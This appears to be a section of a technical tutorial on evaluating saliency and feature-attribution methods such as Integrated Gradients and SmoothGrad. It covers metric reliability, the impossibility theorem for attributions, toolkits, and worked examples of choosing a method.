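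### When the evidence lies outside the box

A box shows where the object is, but the network's evidence may be elsewhere. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some boxes miss relevant objects and others include a lot of background. In their examples, an IG baseline of the opposite colour to a dog gave more of the dog's pixels non-zero scores, while one of the same colour shifted the scores to the background. A box test could therefore score a baseline highly because it contrasts with the object, even if the network relied on something else.

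Better boxes would not solve the main problem, which is that a faithful map can score badly when the network uses evidence outside the box. A network might recognise a boat partly from the water around it, and a faithful map would then highlight the water. In the extreme case of Yeh and colleagues' caption-reading network, a perfect map would highlight only the caption, and its energy game score for a box around the bird would be zero.

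## Choosing a method when the measures disagree

The tests described so far rank the three methods in different orders. A user who wants to rely on one of these tests needs to know whether it ranks methods consistently and whether its rankings match those of other tests of the same property.

### How reliable the measures are

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their approach from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners give the same people similar marks. They treated each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures as an examiner ranking the attribution methods, and measured how well the rankings agreed. The methods were the absolute gradient, the gradient times the input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and DeepSHAP (an approximation of Shapley values), with an edge filter as a control. They did not test IG or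 SG, so their results are about the measures, not about how the three methods rank.

Tomsett and colleagues used three measures. Two were deletion tests, one removing the highest-scored pixels first and the other the lowest-scored. The third, faithfulness, is the correlation between pixels' scores and the change in output when each pixel is replaced on its own. They ran every test with two kinds of replacement, the average colour and random colours.

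They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the pictures' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every picture gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

| Measure | Average colour | Random colours | Average colour, with edge filter | Random colours, with edge filter |
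|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Highest first, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Lowest first, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The highest alpha, 0.48, is well below 0.65, but an average over many pictures can still be informative when alpha is low. With two methods and many pictures, alpha equals $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of pictures won by the method that wins more often. An alpha of 0.48 then corresponds to winning on 85% of pictures, and 0.04 to winning on 60%. Over 10,000 pictures, a 60% share is enough to show which method wins more often, but that method would still have a 40% chance of giving the worse map for a single new picture. Tomsett and colleagues ranked four or five methods, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

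The measures also disagreed with one another. A good map should get a high deletion score when its highest-ranked pixels are removed first and a low one when its lowest-ranked pixels are removed first, so the two scores should be negatively correlated across pictures. The correlation was positive for every method, from 0.11 for the edge filter to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. A likely reason is that some pictures lose their class easily whichever pixels are removed, so the score partly measures the picture instead of the map. Comparing methods on the same pictures removes much of this effect.

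More recent work found better agreement when it compared rankings of methods instead of scores for single pictures. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents with text and images, found strong correlations between the rankings from several deletion and correlation measures. Sensitivity-$n$ agreed with them moderately, at about 0.5 to 0.65. A measure abbreviated "infin", apparently infidelity, did not correlate with any of the others. This could be because infidelity without rescaling depends on the size of the attribution scores, which correlation measures ignore.

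Measures that agree can still be wrong, because they may share a flaw. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which adapts Tomsett's checks, treats reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that infidelity and max-sensitivity give only a rough indication of how a method compares with its competitors when the correct attributions are unknown. It therefore proposes a benchmark of unit tests for attribution methods.

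### Settings that reverse a ranking

When Tomsett and colleagues replaced the highest-scored pixels first, the top-ranked method depended on the replacement colour. Gradient times input ranked first with the average colour, and DeepSHAP ranked first with random colours. When they replaced the lowest-scored pixels first, gradient times input ranked last, and an edge filter, included as a control, was among the best. The edge filter gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these with the average colour removes little information. Without this control, the test would have seemed to identify a good explanation.

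Changing the radius can have the same effect on max-sensitivity. The table uses $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 1.2$, with unscaled maps and SG noise of standard deviation 1.

| Radius | Plain gradient | SG | IG, average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.167 |

The plain gradient goes from best to worst at the larger radius because that radius includes the bend at $x = 1$. The user has to choose a radius that matches the intended use, as with the perturbations for infidelity.

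### The impossibility theorem

Even a perfectly reliable measure cannot help if the attribution scores lack the information the user wants. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that this can happen with IG and with SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

They consider a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature moved by up to $\delta$ from its current value. For example, would a higher credit score raise or lower a person's predicted risk of default? The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

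- *Completeness* again means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, but the baseline output may now be an average over several baselines.
- *Linearity* means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

The theorem also requires a baseline outside the $\delta$ neighbourhood and a class of models flexible enough to behave differently near the input than far from it. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

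A user might apply a rule to the score to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". By the theorem, the rule's worst-case rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which is the total a coin flip achieves.

Three functions of one feature show why. All equal 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 2$, but they behave differently within 0.5 of the input.

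| Function | Slope near x = 2 | IG | Plain gradient | SG, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 0.5 at x = 1.5, then has slope 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Rises to 1.5 at x = 1.5, then has slope −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.38 |

By completeness, IG gives 1 in every row, so the IG score alone cannot distinguish a rising function from a falling one. IG can also give different scores to functions that behave the same near the input. The constant function $f(x) = 1$ matches $\min(x, 1)$ near $x = 2$, but its IG score is 0.

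The proof extends this to many features by using models in which only one feature matters. Linearity and completeness then require that feature's score to equal the change in output from the baseline to the input. Changing the model far from the input can give this difference any value without affecting the model's behaviour near the input.

IG satisfies both completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from its scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes a different claim when it describes the theorem as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties.

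The theorem covers the worst case, and results for trained networks may be better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add a result about averages. For the functions $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, they state that the score's sign does not match the slope's at least a quarter of the time. Their only condition on the baseline is that $x^n$ averages between 1/2 and 1 over it.

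This condition is not enough. For $n = 2$, IG gives the wrong sign 31% of the time with a baseline that averages over −0.8 and 0.8, but only 2% of the time with a single baseline at 0.8, even though both baselines meet the condition. The stated result holds if the baseline also has a mean of zero. How often IG gives the wrong sign for the slope therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

For small enough changes, the plain gradient answers the user's question correctly, though how small depends on the function.

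### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested IG, SHAP, the plain gradient, SG and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) on five tabular datasets and three sets of small pictures. For each dataset they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 examples. They moved one feature at a time across a range of 10% of its spread in either direction and recorded the output. The attribution then had to answer two questions:

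- Does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it does?
- Does the output respond to this feature more strongly than to 80% of the features in a reference sample?

IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SG and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks but failed on others. On images, all five methods did about as well as guessing. The results are curves without summary numbers, so they do not show whether SG beat the plain gradient.

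The test for the first question probably made IG look worse than necessary. It treated a high score as a sign that raising the feature raises the output, but IG multiplies the average gradient by the feature's value minus its baseline. For the linear model $f(x) = 2x$ with a baseline of 0, the IG score at $x = -1$ is −2, although raising $x$ raises the output. The test used the average of the data as one baseline, and many feature values lie below an average. IG generally did better with the other baseline, each feature's minimum, which avoids the problem. Dividing the scores by the difference from the baseline would have been a fairer test, but the theorem would still apply because it covers every rule based on the score.

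### Replies to the theorem

A defender of IG can answer that it was designed to measure contributions, whereas the user in the theorem wants a slope. In all three rows of the table, the IG value correctly matches the output's rise of 1 between the baseline and the input. This defence works only for people who interpret IG values as contributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival, and they show that such an inference can be wrong.

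*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes scoring groups of features, calls the theorem unsurprising because a linear summary cannot capture a highly non-linear model. But the models in the proof can be very simple, like the three functions above. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that any summary loses information, but argue that the lost information can be exactly what the user asked about.

Another response is to choose a more meaningful baseline. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) recommends a counterfactual for medical data, which is a similar input that would get a different result. It measures the error in IG's scores as their distance from the IG map for the ideal counterfactual. It proves that the upper bound on this error shrinks as the baseline gets closer to that counterfactual, if the gradients are bounded and do not change too fast, but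 the error itself may not shrink. The result can help a user who wants to know why a scan was classified as diseased instead of healthy, but IG still does not measure local slope.

### Software for running the tests

Three free toolkits cover most of the measures:

- Captum computes infidelity and max-sensitivity.
- Quantus has the widest range. According to *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), it sorts its measures into faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic groups. In these terms, infidelity and deletion tests measure faithfulness, max-sensitivity measures robustness, and object boxes test localisation.
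- *OpenXAI* (2022) combines datasets, explanation methods, evaluation measures and public leaderboards.

A toolkit makes a measure easier to run but not more reliable. For example, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) chose the Faithfulness Estimate from the Quantus toolkit as well suited to tabular data. This measure comes from the same 2018 paper as the faithfulness measure that Tomsett and colleagues tested, which never had an alpha above 0.18. Their study used images, so anyone using the Faithfulness Estimate on tabular data should check its reliability there. Leaderboard rankings also apply only to the data, models and settings tested, so a user with a different model should rerun the comparison.

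### A procedure for choosing

1. *State the question as a comparison.* Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how to combine the results. The setting can settle some of these. US lenders, for instance, must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, so a test for that purpose should judge a short list of reasons instead of a full set of scores.
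2. *Check whether a direct test would answer it.* If the question is whether a watermark affects the output, one can change the watermark and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on ten pixels more than 90% of the time without false alarms, for a 5% change in the pixels, an output change above 1% and a model whose slope never exceeds 1.
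3. *Pick the measure that matches the question.* The table after this list gives starting points.
4. *Add a random attribution as a control.* Tomsett and colleagues averaged over 100 random pixel orders. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) offers another reference point by comparing an explanation's score with that of its inverse, and Quantus includes an implementation. Stability tests also need a constant map.
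5. *Vary the settings.* Use at least two fills or baselines, two noise levels and two radii, all chosen before seeing the results.
6. *Report the uncertainty.* Subtract one method's score from the other's on each picture and give a confidence interval for the average difference. In an illustrative test on 200 pictures, an average difference of 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.20 has a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.058, which only just excludes zero.
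7. *Choose by a rule fixed in advance.* A reasonable rule is to prefer a method that beats the control and its rivals under every relevant setting. If the methods are tied, use the plain gradient, which is the cheapest.

| Question | Measure | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Which small change would raise the output? | Infidelity with small steps | Plain gradient |
| How much did a region add compared with a reference picture? | Infidelity with regions replaced by the reference | IG |
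| Which pixels does the answer depend on? | Deletion and insertion with several fills | No clear favourite |
| Does the map stay the same after harmless changes? | Max-sensitivity or overlap of the top pixels | SG |

Results from one trained network may not carry over to another. *Signal or noise?*, a study of heart-recording classifiers, compared attribution maps from networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. The average correlation between the maps was only 0.52, although all the networks performed well. The networks may have used different evidence, so the low correlation does not prove that the maps were wrong. Either way, a claim about a type of model needs evidence from several trained copies.

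### A developer who suspects the background

Suppose a developer suspects that a wolf classifier relies on snow. They can test this directly by replacing the snow with grass in a few hundred pictures and measuring how far the wolf logit falls. Replacing an equally large area of other background shows how much of the fall comes from the editing itself. Because the developer already suspects snow, these tests may be enough.

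Attribution is useful when the developer does not know which object to suspect and wants to search thousands of pictures. The right method is then the one that most clearly reveals a known dependence. To find it, the developer trains one network on pictures in which wolves always appear with snow, and another on pictures in which snow appears equally often with every animal. Editing the snow confirms that only the first network relies on it. For each method, the developer measures the share of the positive score that falls on snow and subtracts the second network's share from the first's.

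The figures below are illustrative. All maps include multiplication by the distance from the baseline, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| Map | Difference, average-colour baseline | Difference, black baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| Plain gradient | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.03 |
| SG | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.09 ± 0.03 |
| IG | 0.18 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |

With these results, the developer should rule out the plain gradient. The results for IG and SG are too close to separate the two methods, and with 50 gradients each they take the same amount of compute. IG suits the question slightly better because the developer can compare the sum of its scores over the snow with the fall in the logit when the baseline colour replaces the snow.

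The network may still use the snow when the snow's score is near zero, so the developer should confirm a reassuring result by editing pictures. Snow can also score high without predicting the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that gradients and IG both give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose one feature is the signal plus some noise and a second feature is the noise alone. A model that subtracts the second from the first recovers the signal, so it uses the second feature even though that feature alone does not predict the label. A network might use the brightness of snow in the same way, to correct for lighting.

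### An auditor who needs stable maps

Suppose an auditor reviews a classifier for chest X-rays, and hospitals sometimes save the same scan in different file formats. The explanation map should not change when only the format does. The auditor tests changes that occur in practice, such as new formats and slight shifts in brightness, instead of uniform noise, and counts only pairs of scans for which the classifier's output stays nearly the same. If someone might alter scans on purpose, the test should also include adversarial changes.

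Doctors will look at the brightest areas, so the auditor measures how many of the top 10% of pixels stay in the top 10%. The auditor also uses rescaled infidelity to calculate the share of the output change that the map fails to predict when patches are removed. This second measure keeps a constant map from being chosen. The auditor sets the requirements before running the test: an overlap of at least 75% and an unpredicted share of at most 80%. These figures are again illustrative.

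| Map | Overlap of top pixels | Output change not predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, new draw each time | 10% | 100% |
| Constant | 100% | 97% |
| Plain gradient | 52% | 88% |
| IG | 64% | 71% |
| SG | 81% | 74% |

SG is the only method that meets both requirements. IG predicts the output slightly better, but its maps change too much for this purpose. If no method had met both, the auditor could have asked for a more stable network or reported that the maps were unsuitable.

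SG's random noise differs from run to run, which can obscure small changes in its score. For $\min(x, 1)$, moving the input from 2 to 1.9 changes the exact SG score by 0.025. With 50 new noisy copies for each input, the measured change typically varies by about 0.075, three times the real change. Using the same 50 noise patterns for both inputs reduces that variation to about 0.022. The auditor should therefore keep the noise patterns the same across inputs and runs, both in the test and in the hospital's software.

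Stable maps are also a poor basis for advice on how to get a different result from a model. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that attribution methods whose scores change continuously with the input can fail to give the right advice near a decision boundary. Two nearly identical inputs there may need very different advice, but a stable map is almost the same for both.
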